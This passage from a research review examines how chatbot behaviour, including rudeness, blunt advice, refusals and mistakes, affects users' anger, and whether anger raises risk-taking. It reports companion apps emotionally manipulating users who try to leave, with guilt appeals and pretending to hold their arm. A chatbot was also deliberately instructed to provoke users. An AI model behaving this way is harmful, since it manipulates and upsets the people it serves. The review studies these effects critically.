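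Studies that test whether a chatbot affects risk-taking through anger have a problem with when to ask about the anger. If participants answer the questions between the chat and a gambling task, answering may alter their anger before it can affect their gambling. If they answer after the task, wins and losses will have changed their mood. Researchers can reasonably put the questions before the task for a randomly chosen half of the participants and check whether the other half gamble differently.

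### Change scores and after-only scores

Some experiments measure anger only after the chat, while others also measure it before and calculate the change. Suppose customers' average anger starts at 60 in both groups and ends at 70 with a rude chatbot and 55 with a polite one. Comparing only the final scores gives a difference of 70 − 55 = 15. The change scores are +10 and −5, which also differ by 15. With random assignment, both methods estimate the same effect. The +10 alone does not estimate that effect, because it has no comparison condition.

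The methods differ in how noisy they are. Call the standard deviation of the ratings σ, and the correlation between a person's ratings before and after r. Then the spread of the scores is

- σ for after-only scores,
- σ√(2(1 − r)) for change scores,
- σ√(1 − r²) for after scores adjusted statistically for the starting score.

With σ = 30 and r = 0.8, the standard deviation is 30 points for the score after the chat alone, 19 after subtracting the starting score, and 18 after adjusting for it. If the chat upsets people in ways that have little to do with how they felt beforehand, so that r = 0.2, the figures are 30, 38 and 29. Subtracting increases the spread whenever r is below 0.5, while adjusting almost never does. Both methods require an extra round of questions before the chat, which may reveal the study's purpose and, if Kassam and Mendes are right, interfere with the anger.

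The timing of the baseline measurement also matters. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a 28-day randomised trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that 981 people completed. The researchers measured loneliness at the start but first measured emotional dependence at the end of week one. They had good reason to wait, since people can hardly rate their dependence on something they have barely used. But the change score for dependence therefore leaves out any change during the first week.

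### Phone prompts in daily life

In *experience sampling*, people answer prompts on their phones about how they feel at that moment, often several times a day. This records their feelings during ordinary life, without relying on memory.

People answer most of the prompts. *Compliance With Mobile Ecological Momentary Assessment of Self-Reported Health-Related Behaviors* pools 68 data sets and finds that participants responded to 81.9% of them. In *Participant Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment in Movement Behavior Research*, which covers adolescents and young adults, the average response rate was 91% for once-a-day diaries and 77% for several prompts a day. These two averages are somewhat inflated because 13 of the paper's 48 studies excluded some participants from their analyses, often those who answered too rarely.

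The unanswered fifth of prompts is probably not random, so it may do more damage than random gaps would. Someone in a rage may swipe the prompt away, and someone overtaking a lorry can't safely answer it, so the gaps are likely to fall in the moments that matter most here.

Prompts can also miss short episodes. Suppose the phone sends one prompt at a random time in each three-hour block and the returns customer stays angry for 40 minutes. If the anger falls within one block, the chance of catching it is 40/180, or about 22%. A prompt that appears when the chat window closes would be more likely to catch it. Phang and colleagues did something similar by questioning participants after each day's required chat. But the daily questions covered only valence and arousal, which may not distinguish fury from terror because a user can feel very bad and very stirred up in either state.

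### Differences between people and within one person

Repeated measurement has another advantage. Suppose Ana's anger averages 15 out of 100 and Ben's averages 50. The 35-point gap is *between-person* variation. If Ben's rating rises to 70 after a chat, the extra 20 points are *within-person* variation:

Ben's rating = Ben's own average + his deviation from it = 50 + 20.

If Ben is angrier than Ana and also drives faster, we learn little about chatbots, because Ben may be younger, more impatient or short of sleep. A chatbot could plausibly change how far Ben is from his own average in ten minutes, so it is more useful to ask whether he drives faster than usual when he is angrier than usual.

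Two online experiments, with 829 participants after exclusions, separated the two kinds of variation. Participants chose repeatedly between two cards with different prizes, losses and odds. Every three to five rounds, for a total of 56 ratings, they moved a slider between "extremely unhappy" and "extremely happy". The researchers subtracted each participant's average from each of their ratings, then divided by that participant's standard deviation. A deviation of one unit then means an equally unusual mood for everyone, even if some people never move the slider to either end.

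In both experiments, people chose the riskier card slightly more often after reporting a worse mood. In a more detailed model of the choices, unhappier people were a little less cautious about possible gains, and each person was also a little less cautious when unhappier than usual. The between-person link was about twice as strong as the within-person link. A simpler regression gave clear evidence only for the within-person link, so the between-person result depends more on the choice of model.

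The analysis controlled for whether people won or lost the previous round, because losing money worsens people's mood and tempts them to win it back. But moods were not assigned at random, so something else, such as boredom, could have affected both mood and choices. The slider, like the PANAS total, also can't distinguish anger from sadness.

### The body and the face

Bodily measures don't depend on what people are willing to admit, but most track valence or arousal rather than a particular emotion. According to *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, heart rate and the activity of facial muscles, such as the one that draws the eyebrows together, mostly track valence, while sweating and pupil widening track arousal.

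Researchers disagree about whether anger has its own bodily pattern. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* calls this idea the "fingerprints hypothesis", and a meta-analysis of physiological studies did not confirm it. However, *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation*, a paper on detecting anger with a pulse sensor, cites a review of 134 studies in which anger fairly consistently raised heart rate and reduced the variation between heartbeats.

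These findings are compatible because anger can reliably raise the heart rate without being the only thing that does. In Kassam and Mendes's experiment, heart rate rose by about 15.5 beats per minute in the anger condition, 10.1 in the shame condition and 3.1 in the control condition. A rise of 12 beats per minute could therefore come from anger, shame or climbing the stairs. A pulse sensor is most useful as a check on what people report when the experiment already makes anger the likely explanation.

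Some psychologists go further and hold that people construct emotions by interpreting variable bodily sensations, so no outward sign could identify a particular emotion. *Exploring effects of response biases in affect induction procedures* concludes from this that researchers should prioritize self-reports and therefore worry more about the biases in them.

Software that reads faces has the same difficulty, and developers usually check it against self-reports anyway. *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026) treats the reports of 20 users as the "ground truth" for judging automatic detection from faces and text. Before the first conversation, nine of the users felt calm, seven attentive, three neutral and one surprised, and most felt pleasant or calm after the sessions. Even good results from this group wouldn't show whether the software could recognise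 a furious customer.

### Emotion inferred from chat text

A company with millions of chat logs can't send every user a questionnaire, so running a classifier on the logs is a natural alternative. The classifier detects only *expressed* emotion, so it would miss the anger of a customer who is upset but types "fine, thanks".

Phang and colleagues' EmoClassifiers consist of 25 questions that a language model answers about a conversation, such as whether the assistant uses a pet name for the user. The model first answers five broad questions, about loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. It answers a narrower question only if it said yes to a related broad one. None of the five is about anger, so the model could skip all the narrower questions for a conversation full of anger.

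In the trial analysis, a single flagged message flagged the whole conversation. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, independently of each other, it will flag 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, of 50-message conversations that contain nothing relevant. Phang and colleagues acknowledged this bias and ran a separate analysis to adjust for it.

The researchers checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples and compared the results with survey answers from around 400 users. People who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often. This is some evidence that the classifiers detect something real, but the survey answers concern users' general view of ChatGPT, so they can't show whether a flagged user felt lonely during the flagged conversation.

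Later checks on chatbot logs have used a researcher's judgement instead. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) classifies conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan as asking, doing or expressing. One of its authors labelled about 50 conversations per country without seeing the classifier's answers. The classifier found 78% of the conversations that the author labelled "expressing", but the author agreed with only 35% of the classifier's "expressing" labels. The classifier's count of these conversations is therefore best read as an upper limit. Nobody knows what the users themselves would have answered.

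Without any such check, the choice of classifier can determine the result. For *CLiVR* (2025), a virtual-reality system for practising conversations with AI-simulated patients, researchers ran seven models on the same 427 user messages. All seven classified most messages as neutral, from about 82% to 93%. But one classified 4.2% as negative (about 18 messages) and another only 0.2% (one message). The researchers never asked users how they felt, so there is no way to tell which model was more accurate.

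The most relevant comparison with self-reports comes from customer service. Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025), in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, had 179 participants chat with what they believed was a bot. Human operators wrote the replies, and in some conversations they steered the participant towards a bad mood. Afterwards, each participant labelled the emotions in their own first conversation, and three outsiders labelled the same messages.

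On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the outsiders agreed with each other at 0.61 and with the participants at 0.21. Of all the messages that either side called angry, both sides chose 23%. For annoyance, this overlap was 15%. The messages that participants called annoyed overlapped almost as much, at 12%, with those that the outsiders called neutral. So anger was among the easier emotions to read, and milder annoyance, which is probably what most bad chatbots cause, was harder. The participants' labels are also imperfect, because they gave them after the conversation and were acting out scenarios, with no refund of their own at stake.

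*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well other people and five language models could identify the emotions that 123 people had reported in 729 of their own social media posts. On a combined accuracy score with a maximum of 1, the models reached 0.40, compared with 0.32 for people who shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and 0.28 for people who differed on at least two of these. The models date from 2024, and current ones may do better, but some of the information about a writer's emotions isn't in the text. For example, one writer introduced a pet dove called Toki with a smiley and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism, while others labelled their own emotional-sounding posts "neutral".

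The people who wrote the posts in this study were asked to label the emotions each post expressed, not what they had felt while writing it, and the posts could be up to a year old. The gap between text and feeling might be larger than the scores indicate, or it might partly result from faulty labels. Li and colleagues accept that no outsider can verify the labels.

An inaccurate classifier can still be useful for comparing two chatbots. If it misses half of each chatbot's angry users, it will tend to rank the two correctly. The comparison becomes unreliable when a chatbot changes how people write. A rude chatbot may provoke swearing from people who are enjoying the argument, and a very courteous one may get polite replies from people who are furious. To check for this, a tester would need self-reports from a random sample of each chatbot's users.

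### Slow changes that people may not report

Ifländer and colleagues object that self-report at the time isn't enough, and their objection is most serious for slow changes. Someone who becomes a little more irritable every month may think that their family has become more annoying.

Even then, self-report may be more reliable than it seems, because people's ratings can reveal a trend they haven't noticed. If Ben rates his irritation honestly every day and his monthly average climbs from 20 to 35, the ratings show a change that he might deny if asked. Comparing such ratings with those of people who used a different chatbot or none could also show whether the chatbot was responsible.

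Comparing a user's ratings over time stops working if the meaning of the ratings changes. After a year of constant irritation, Ben may give a rating of 20 to an evening he would once have rated 35. Researchers could check for this by asking him to rate the same short stories about irritating events at the start and end of the year. If he rates the stories as milder the second time, he is using the scale differently.

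Researchers could also use evidence other than the person's own ratings. Friends or relatives could rate how easily Ben loses his temper, preferably without knowing which group he is in. Records could show how often he calls people or how well he sleeps. Researchers could also ask a random half of long-term users to stop using the chatbot for a month, then ask both halves to judge the past year, though those who stopped might be missing the chatbot, which would affect their answers.

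None of these measures would settle the question alone. Ben might call his friends less because he has a new job, and his relatives' dislike of chatbots might bias their ratings. But if the friends' ratings, the records and the story ratings were all the same in both groups of a large enough trial, that would be good evidence against a substantial hidden harm. Someone who still believed in one would have to say what else it should have changed.

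## Whether model outputs make users angry

In *Does it matter who is rude?*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, Ludlage (2026) tested directly whether a chatbot can make people angry by instructing one to be rude and then asking its users how they felt. The study had 104 participants.

### A chatbot with instructions to annoy

Each participant chatted online for four minutes with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. Ludlage randomly assigned them to a polite or an impolite version, and told some that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was another participant. Afterwards, participants rated twelve feelings, mostly from the PANAS list, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

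The impolite chatbot was instructed to annoy the other person. It had to be blunt and sarcastic, pick an argument quickly, and bring up politics or religion if necessary, but never use slurs, threats or hate speech. In one sample reply to someone who likes sports, it calls sports pointless, "overpaid idiots running around".

These are the average ratings from people who believed they were talking to a chatbot, with standard deviations in brackets:

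| Feeling | Impolite (25 people) | Polite (35 people) | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 2.64 (1.29) | 1.49 (0.95) | 1.04 |
| Irritable | 3.44 (1.56) | 2.14 (1.40) | 0.89 |
| Upset | 3.00 (1.35) | 1.66 (1.08) | 1.11 |
| Nervous | 2.20 (1.29) | 1.63 (1.06) | 0.49 |

Ludlage doesn't report d, but it follows from the other figures. Because the two groups have different standard deviations, we first combine them, giving more weight to the larger group. For anger:

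combined standard deviation = √[(24 × 1.287² + 34 × 0.951²) / 58] = 1.103

d = (2.64 − 1.49) / 1.103 = 1.04

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random person from the impolite group would be angrier than a random person from the polite group about 77% of the time. But with only 60 people, the true effect size (Cohen's d) could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 1.6.

The effect was large relative to the variation between people, but the anger was mild. The average anger rating among users of the rude chatbot was 2.64, below the middle of the scale, so the typical user leaned towards denying that they had felt angry, though they leaned towards agreeing that they had felt irritable. The rude chatbot also made people more upset and somewhat more nervous.

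People who thought they were talking to a human reacted more strongly to rudeness. Their anger averaged 3.65 with the rude partner and 1.58 with the polite one, a d of about 2.06. With a polite partner, the human or machine label made almost no difference. Ludlage suggests that people may overlook rudeness from a machine because they don't think it has real intentions.

That may be right, but the two rude versions also had different instructions. The supposed human, "Tom", was told to make the other person "genuinely upset", double down if they reacted emotionally, and escalate if they stayed calm. The rude chatbot had no such instructions, so Tom may have behaved worse. The statistical evidence is also weak. Ludlage tested whether the label changed the effect of rudeness on each of twelve feelings, and only anger and pride passed the usual 5% threshold. A single test of all twelve together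 found no clear difference.

When Ludlage asked people how talking to the rude chatbot had made them feel, several called it funny, sassy or entertaining, while others found it mean or judgmental. Irritability ratings also varied more among people who met the rude chatbot (standard deviation 1.56) than among those who met Tom (0.75), whose ratings were more uniformly high. The average increase of 1.15 points in anger therefore probably combines some people who were much angrier with others who were amused.

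Ludlage recruited a small sample online, and most participants were young, highly educated and from the Netherlands. The results cover only the 45 people in the impolite groups and the 59 in the polite groups who finished the study. A split like that can easily arise by chance, but it could also mean that some of the angriest people quit, which would make the average anger ratings too low. But participants rated their feelings only once, just after an obviously hostile chat, so demand effects may have raised the anger ratings. Ludlage also didn't measure what participants did afterwards.

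Ludlage's experiment can't separate the effect of a chatbot's rude tone from the effect of its disagreeing with people. The rude chatbot had to disagree with people, while the polite one was forbidden to. Ludlage combined rudeness and disagreement on purpose, reasoning that rudeness is only believable when there is some conflict. Ludlage concludes that rude language alone was enough to annoy people, because the chatbot worked properly, but a polite chatbot that contradicted everything people said for four minutes might also annoy them.

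### The same advice in different tones

Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, come closer to isolating tone, because every version of their chatbot disagreed with the user and recommended the same kind of change. They asked 158 people in the United States to imagine planning something unwise, such as buying a large television when they should be saving money. Participants told the chatbot their plan, and it tried to correct them in one of three styles:

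- *direct*: "You should not buy a new larger television."
- *polite*: a suggestion that they might consider an alternative, sometimes adding that the chatbot respected their choice.
- *verbal leakage*: an apparent slip that revealed disapproval, followed by a milder suggestion, as when the chatbot began to call a meal unhealthy and then corrected itself.

Each person did this twice, with different scenarios, and rated how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated the message made them. The average rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 2.45 for the direct style, 1.73 for the polite style and 2.39 for the slips. The difference from the polite style was d = 0.70 for the direct style and d = 0.64 for the slips.

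Cox and colleagues explain the anger through *psychological reactance*, the response people have when they feel something threatens their freedom to choose. Participants felt that the direct chatbot threatened their freedom more than the polite one did (2.75 against 2.00, also out of 7). Some reacted by wanting to do the opposite of what the chatbot advised. One participant wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm", despite knowing its advice was correct.

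A blunt message can push someone towards what it warns against, which matters for the link between anger and behaviour. When participants described how the chatbot had affected their plans, about 52% of answers about the direct version reported no effect, compared with 27% for the polite version. Changes of plan were reported in 11% of answers about the direct version and 33% about the polite version. However, these were intentions in imagined situations, where participants had nothing real to lose.

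The analysis also appears to treat each person's two ratings as if they came from different people, which would make the results look more certain than they are. Even the direct chatbot's average rating was well below the middle of the scale. Ordinary bossiness seems to mildly annoy most people, but some participants found the polite chatbot bland or patronising.

### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

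A reply can threaten someone's freedom without giving advice. Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when users of these apps try to leave.

Researchers tested six popular apps by having a language model play the user. The model exchanged four pairs of messages with each app, then said it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies to this farewell from each app. On average, 37.4% of the replies from five of the apps were attempts to manipulate the user into staying (an earlier version of the paper gave 43%). The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, made no such attempts.

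The paper's later experiments involved over 3,000 US adults. One experiment, with 1,161 participants, measured anger. Participants chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then sent a goodbye. Jessie gave either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies copied from the real apps. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer. People sent an average of 0.23 more messages after the neutral farewell, 3.60 after Jessie offered to say "one more thing", and 1.59 after Jessie pretended to grab their arm and refused to let them go.

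Participants also rated how angry, curious and guilty Jessie's reply made them feel, and how much they expected to enjoy continuing. De Freitas and colleagues used these ratings to look for *mediators*, variables through which a cause produces its effect. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five manipulative replies, but not the extra time. This is consistent with people sending a quick retort and then leaving. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, while guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects.

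The evidence that anger caused the extra messages is weaker than the evidence that Jessie's replies did, because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but couldn't do the same with anger. Participants also rated their feelings after the conversation ended, and someone who had spent five minutes arguing might remember being angrier at the start than they were.

People's messages help to show which replies annoyed them. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which the participant wrote back after a manipulative reply. About 33% of people pushed back when the chatbot pretended to grab their arm, with messages such as "Are you threatening me?" The figure was 21% after "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" and 4% after "one more thing". The "one more thing" reply held people longest but provoked the least resistance, so a company that tracked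 only the length of its conversations would learn little about anger.

Of the people who wrote back, 15% reacted negatively and 43% were polite. Some reassured Jessie before leaving. The negative reactions include discomfort as well as anger. The percentages leave out people who closed the window without replying, some of whom may have been the most annoyed.

A toxicity classifier probably wouldn't flag most of these replies, unlike the Leiden chatbot's insults. "Please don't leave" is friendly enough in another setting, but here it is annoying because the user has just decided to leave. Even Ludlage's polite chatbot was instructed to keep talking if someone said goodbye, and a few participants found its persistence or repeated questions slightly annoying.

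### Refusals and mistakes

Far more people probably encounter a refusal than a chatbot that pretends to hold their arm. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 US adults 18 questions with AI responses. Some responses were correct, some were false, and most participants also saw two or four refusals. Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5.

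People rated their satisfaction with unexplained refusals at about 1.23, close to the lowest possible rating. They preferred even false answers to refusals, although they rated the false answers less accurate than the correct ones. With two refusals, adding a reason, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91. With four, the same explanations raised it only from 1.24 to 1.41, an increase too small to distinguish clearly from chance. The returns chatbot's explanation of the 30-day rule may therefore help the first time but do little by the fourth.

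But a low satisfaction score doesn't show that a participant was angry. The participants hadn't chosen the questions and lost nothing when the AI failed to answer. They could give a refusal the lowest score because it contained no answer, without feeling much about it. Someone trying to recover 90 dollars has more reason to be angry, so the experiment may also understate how angry refusals make people in ordinary use.

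Research on frustration comes closer to measuring anger. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), an experiment with 480 people, found that participants tended to be less frustrated the more they thought the model had complied with their request. The causation could also run the other way, since a frustrated person may judge the same reply more harshly. Nahar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which brief refusals without a reason frustrated people more than informative ones. The wording of a refusal therefore seems to affect frustration, though people would still rather get what they asked for.

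A model's mistakes may frustrate users more than its tone does. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) reports an experiment that varied a model's competence and warmth separately. Frustration was 2.16 points lower with the most competent version than with the least competent, but only 0.74 points lower with the warmest version than with the coldest. Raising competence from the lowest level to the middle one accounted for 1.95 of the 2.16 points.

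The comparison depends on how much the versions differed. A chatbot that gets everything wrong might be a more extreme case than one that is merely cold, and a cruel enough chatbot could presumably frustrate people more than an incompetent one. Still, the threefold difference makes it doubtful that friendlier wording would fix most frustration with chatbots. It is also consistent with Ludlage's remark that earlier studies mostly found anger when a chatbot failed or misunderstood the user.

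None of this establishes how often frustration with mistakes becomes anger. That may depend on whether users blame a wrong answer on the chatbot's maker or on their own phrasing of the question.

### Chatbots that calm people down

Chatbots can also talk to people who are already angry about something else. In *Managing Anger*, a working paper from the University of California, Los Angeles, Li and Shih asked 1,208 employed US adults to describe an incident at work that had angered them. Participants then discussed it with GPT-4o for at least five rounds of messages. The model used *cognitive reappraisal*, which means helping someone see an event differently, for example by suggesting that a hurtful colleague might have problems of their own.

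Average anger about the incident fell from 5.31 to 4.10 on a scale from 1 to 7. Li and Shih also varied two features of the conversation. They told some people that their partner was an AI and others that it was a human expert called Emily Carter. And in half of the conditions, the chatbot also acknowledged and shared the person's feelings, a technique called *emotional validation*. The average falls in anger were:

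| Supposed partner | Reappraisal only | With emotional validation |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.92 | 1.18 |
| Human | 1.24 | 1.49 |

The overall fall of 1.21 points is weak evidence that chatbots calm people, because every participant chatted with one. Asking people to recall and describe an infuriating incident probably stirs up their anger, which might then fade whatever they do next. The chat gave it time to fade, since the chatbot waited between 30 and 50 seconds before each reply. Writing about the incident may also have calmed them. A comparison with a group that described the incident and then waited quietly for the same time would have shown how much of the fall the chat caused.

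The comparison between the two AI-labelled groups is more informative, because they differed only in emotional validation. Validation reduced anger by an extra 0.26 points (d of about 0.19). The effect is small, but it is some evidence against the worry that sympathising with angry people keeps them angry, at least when the chatbot also encourages them to rethink the event.

The apparent advantage of the human label is harder to interpret. Li and Shih excluded 87 people who didn't believe that their partner was human, but applied no similar test to the AI groups. The people left in the human groups may therefore have been more trusting, and perhaps easier to calm. UCLA Anderson Review's *AI Chatbots That Lead With Empathy Can Help Manage Workplace Anger* also overstates the result by reporting that all participants were less angry after the chat. Average anger fell in every group, but individual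 changes varied so much (a standard deviation of about 1.4 points in the AI groups) that some people almost certainly ended up no calmer.

These results don't conflict with the Leiden ones. One experiment used GPT-4o to try to reduce anger at a colleague, while the other used GPT-5-mini to try to provoke anger at the model itself. Together, they show that a model's instructions can change how angry people are, and that both sympathy and hostility can have an effect. But Li and Shih asked only about anger over the original incident, and a chatbot that helps someone forgive their manager might still annoy them by misunderstanding the story.

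### How much anger comes from ordinary use

Three of the experiments give average anger ratings, so we can compare their effects directly. The table shows each difference in points, as a share of the largest difference the scale allows, and as d.

| Experiment and comparison | Difference in anger | Share of scale | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ludlage: rude or polite "human" | 2.07 | 52% | 2.06 |
| Ludlage: rude or polite chatbot | 1.15 | 29% | 1.04 |
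| Cox and colleagues: direct or polite advice | 0.72 | 12% | 0.70 |
| Li and Shih: AI without or with validation | 0.26 | 4% | 0.19 |

The effects are smaller when the chatbot's behaviour is more ordinary. Few companies would tell a customer-service chatbot to be sarcastic and start arguments about religion, but many chatbots give blunt advice, and most probably miss some chances to be sympathetic. The experiments also differ in other ways, including their questions and participants, so the table gives only a rough ranking. It leaves out refusals and mistakes because the experiments on them measured satisfaction or frustration instead of anger. This omission matters because refusals and mistakes are probably among the most common ways a polite chatbot annoys people.

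The farewell study comes closest to measuring how often a provocation occurs in real products. Before testing the apps, De Freitas and colleagues searched conversations from three chatbots for goodbyes and found them in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations. If companion apps manipulate users after 37.4% of goodbyes, a user would meet such a reply in roughly

0.115 × 0.374 = 4% to 0.232 × 0.374 = 9%

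of conversations. This is a crude estimate, because the goodbye rates and the manipulation rate mostly come from different apps, and longer conversations contain more goodbyes. Most of the people who meet such a reply won't get angry, either, if Jessie's users are a guide. So this one tactic probably angers people in no more than a few percent of companion chats, and it is unlikely to arise at all when someone asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet.

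There is no comparable estimate for refusals, mistakes or bluntness. The experiments show that these can dissatisfy, frustrate or irritate people, but in each experiment the researchers controlled how often participants encountered them. For example, researchers chose the refusal rate of four in 18, so it isn't evidence of how many refusals a typical user gets in a week.

It is also unclear who gets angriest. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, people with a stronger need for definite answers gave worse overall ratings to systems that refused, but weren't noticeably more dissatisfied with the refusals themselves. People who believe they are talking to a human may take rudeness harder, though this is uncertain because Tom's instructions were harsher. The most plausible guess is that anger depends heavily on what the user has at stake. Participants in nearly all of these experiments had nothing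 at stake. They imagined a purchase, read answers to someone else's questions or chatted because a researcher was paying them. A customer who needs a refund, or a patient who needs an appointment, could react much more strongly to the same words.

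## Whether anger makes people take more risks

If a rude chatbot makes someone 15 points angrier, that matters to other drivers only if anger changes how people drive. Psychologists have studied anger and risk-taking for about 25 years, though in most studies the anger didn't come from a computer. In a typical experiment, some participants write about an event that infuriated them, others write about their evening routine, and then everyone plays a gambling game.

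### How anger could affect an unrelated decision

Most of these experiments are based on the appraisal-tendency framework, which Lerner and Keltner proposed in *Beyond valence* (2000). The framework builds on earlier work about *appraisals*, people's judgements about what is happening to them, such as how pleasant it is, how certain they are about it, who controls it and who is responsible. Anger and fear are both unpleasant, but an angry person typically feels certain about what happened and thinks that people can control such things, while a frightened person feels neither certain nor in control.

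For the returns customer, the theory works like this:

1. The chatbot refuses the refund. The customer is sure what happened and sure that the shop could have acted differently, so they get angry.
2. The anger inclines them to see the next few situations as clear and controllable too.
3. On the way home they come up behind a lorry. The gap in the oncoming traffic seems more predictable, and the outcome more in their own hands, than on a calm day.
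4. The risk looks smaller, so they overtake.

Under the framework, anger should also affect only decisions that involve the same kinds of judgement, and the effect should stop once the original problem is gone. If the shop sends the 90 dollars before the customer reaches the car, anger should not affect how the customer drives home.

The prediction for sadness is less clear. Sad people feel less certain and less in control than angry people do, which should make them more cautious. But sadness also involves a sense of loss, and sad people tend to look for rewards to make up for it, which might lead them to take risks.

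### Rival theories

The oldest alternative is based only on valence. People in a bad mood expect bad outcomes, so anger, fear and sadness should all make them more cautious. *Affect infusion*, a refinement of this idea, holds that a mood affects a decision by bringing matching thoughts and memories to mind. Mood should therefore matter most when someone has to think a problem through and least when they already know what they want.

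*Mood maintenance* predicts the opposite. Happy people avoid gambles because losing would spoil their mood, while unhappy people have less of a good mood to protect and might feel better if they won.

A fourth theory is that arousal affects risk-taking. In *Emotion and Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2016), FeldmanHall, Glimcher and colleagues found that bodily arousal predicted more gambling when people didn't know the odds, but not when they did. Anger and fear both involve high arousal, so if this theory is right, both should increase gambling on unknown odds.

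| Theory | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appraisal tendency | More risk | Less risk | Less than anger, possibly more than calm |
| Valence | Less risk | Less risk | Less risk |
| Affect infusion | Less risk, mainly in decisions that need thought | Same as anger | Same as anger |
| Mood maintenance | More risk | More risk | More risk |
| Arousal | More risk if the odds are unknown | Same as anger | Little change |

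If angry people take more risks than calm people, that counts against the valence and affect-infusion theories but is consistent with the other three. To separate the appraisal-tendency framework from the remaining two, researchers also need a fear group. They still need the calm group, because without it they can't tell whether anger made people bolder or fear made them more timid. Few of the experiments below include both a fear group and a calm group.

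The evidence on valence alone is contradictory. Bennett, Fulton and Forbes (2024) note that some researchers have found that people take more risks in good moods, and others have found the reverse. In their own card-choice experiments, people made slightly riskier choices after being in a worse mood, which fits mood maintenance better than the valence theory.

### Lerner and Keltner's four studies

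The best-known evidence for the framework comes from Lerner and Keltner's *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001). The researchers made people angry or afraid in only one of its four studies, and in the other three used questionnaires to measure how angry or fearful people generally were.

Study 1 used a well-known puzzle in which people choose between two programmes for fighting an epidemic that will otherwise kill 600 people. One saves 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 people on average, so choosing the second shows a willingness to take risks. Another version describes the same programmes in terms of deaths instead of lives saved, which usually makes people more willing to gamble. Among 75 students, the more fearful tended to avoid the gamble and the angrier tended to choose it, whichever version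 they read.

In Studies 2 and 3, people estimated their own chances of experiencing various future events. Angry people were optimistic, like happy people and unlike fearful ones. Valence alone doesn't easily explain this, because anger and fear are both unpleasant.

A questionnaire about temperament can't show that anger makes people take more risks. People who lose their temper easily may also differ from others in age, confidence or other ways that could affect how they gamble. A chatbot also can't change someone's temperament in a short conversation. Study 4 is the most relevant to chatbots because Lerner and Keltner induced the emotions. Anger and fear again had opposite effects, and people's sense of control helped to explain the difference.

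The statistical evidence from the earlier studies is not very strong, which is partly why Lu, Efendić and Feldman (2025) chose to repeat the first three in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*. The original p-values included 0.055 and 0.08. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if there is no real effect, and psychologists usually require it to be below 0.05. Lerner and Keltner justified counting these results by using one-tailed tests. These tests consider only differences in the predicted direction, which halves the p-value. Lu and colleagues took this as a sign that the studies may have been too small.

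### Real money and other people

Participants have nothing at stake when they choose between imaginary health programmes, but Kugler, Connolly and Ordóñez (2012), in *Emotion, Decision, and Risk*, used substantial amounts of real money. Participants wrote about something that made them angry or afraid, then chose between lotteries. The fearful participants chose the safer option more often than the angry ones did, as in earlier studies with imaginary rewards.

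In a second experiment, the outcome depended on another person's choice instead of a random device. The pattern reversed, and angry participants were substantially more cautious than fearful ones. To check that the new payoffs hadn't caused the reversal, Kugler and colleagues ran a third experiment with the same options and payoffs but replaced the other person with a lottery. Angry participants again took more risks than fearful ones.

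One possible explanation is that anger is usually about someone else's bad behaviour, so an angry person expects more of it from others. If so, anger at a chatbot might make the returns customer more willing to buy a volatile share but less willing to lend money to a colleague. Overtaking a lorry would be hard to classify, because the outcome depends partly on speed and distance and partly on what other drivers do.

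The results also raise a problem for the framework's last step, in which angry people take risks because the risks look smaller. Kugler and colleagues found differences in how willing people were to take a risk, but not in how much risk they thought there was. The main comparison was between anger and fear, so the gap in the lottery experiments might have come mostly from fear.

### Three balloon experiments

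*Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk-Taking* (Ferrer, Maclay, Lerner and colleagues, 2017) compared angry people with calm ones on the balloon task. Each pump earned five cents, but a burst wiped out everything earned on that balloon. Participants didn't know the odds of a burst and had to learn them as they played.

In the first experiment, participants wrote about something that had made them angry or sad, or about their daily evening activities. They then watched a matching film clip, such as a scene from *My Bodyguard* for the anger group or a clip about the Great Barrier Reef for the neutral group. The other two experiments had no sadness group. The measure of risk-taking combined how much participants pumped with how much they earned, although earnings also depend on luck.

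These are the effects of anger on that measure. A positive d means that angry people took more risks.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 106 | 64 | 78 |
| Angry people compared with | Neutral and sad | Neutral | Neutral |
| Everyone | d = 0.31 (p = 0.012) | d = 0.13 (p = 0.619) | d = 0.16 (p = 0.494) |
| Men | No clear difference from women | d = 0.48 (p = 0.259) | d = 0.75 (p = 0.030) |
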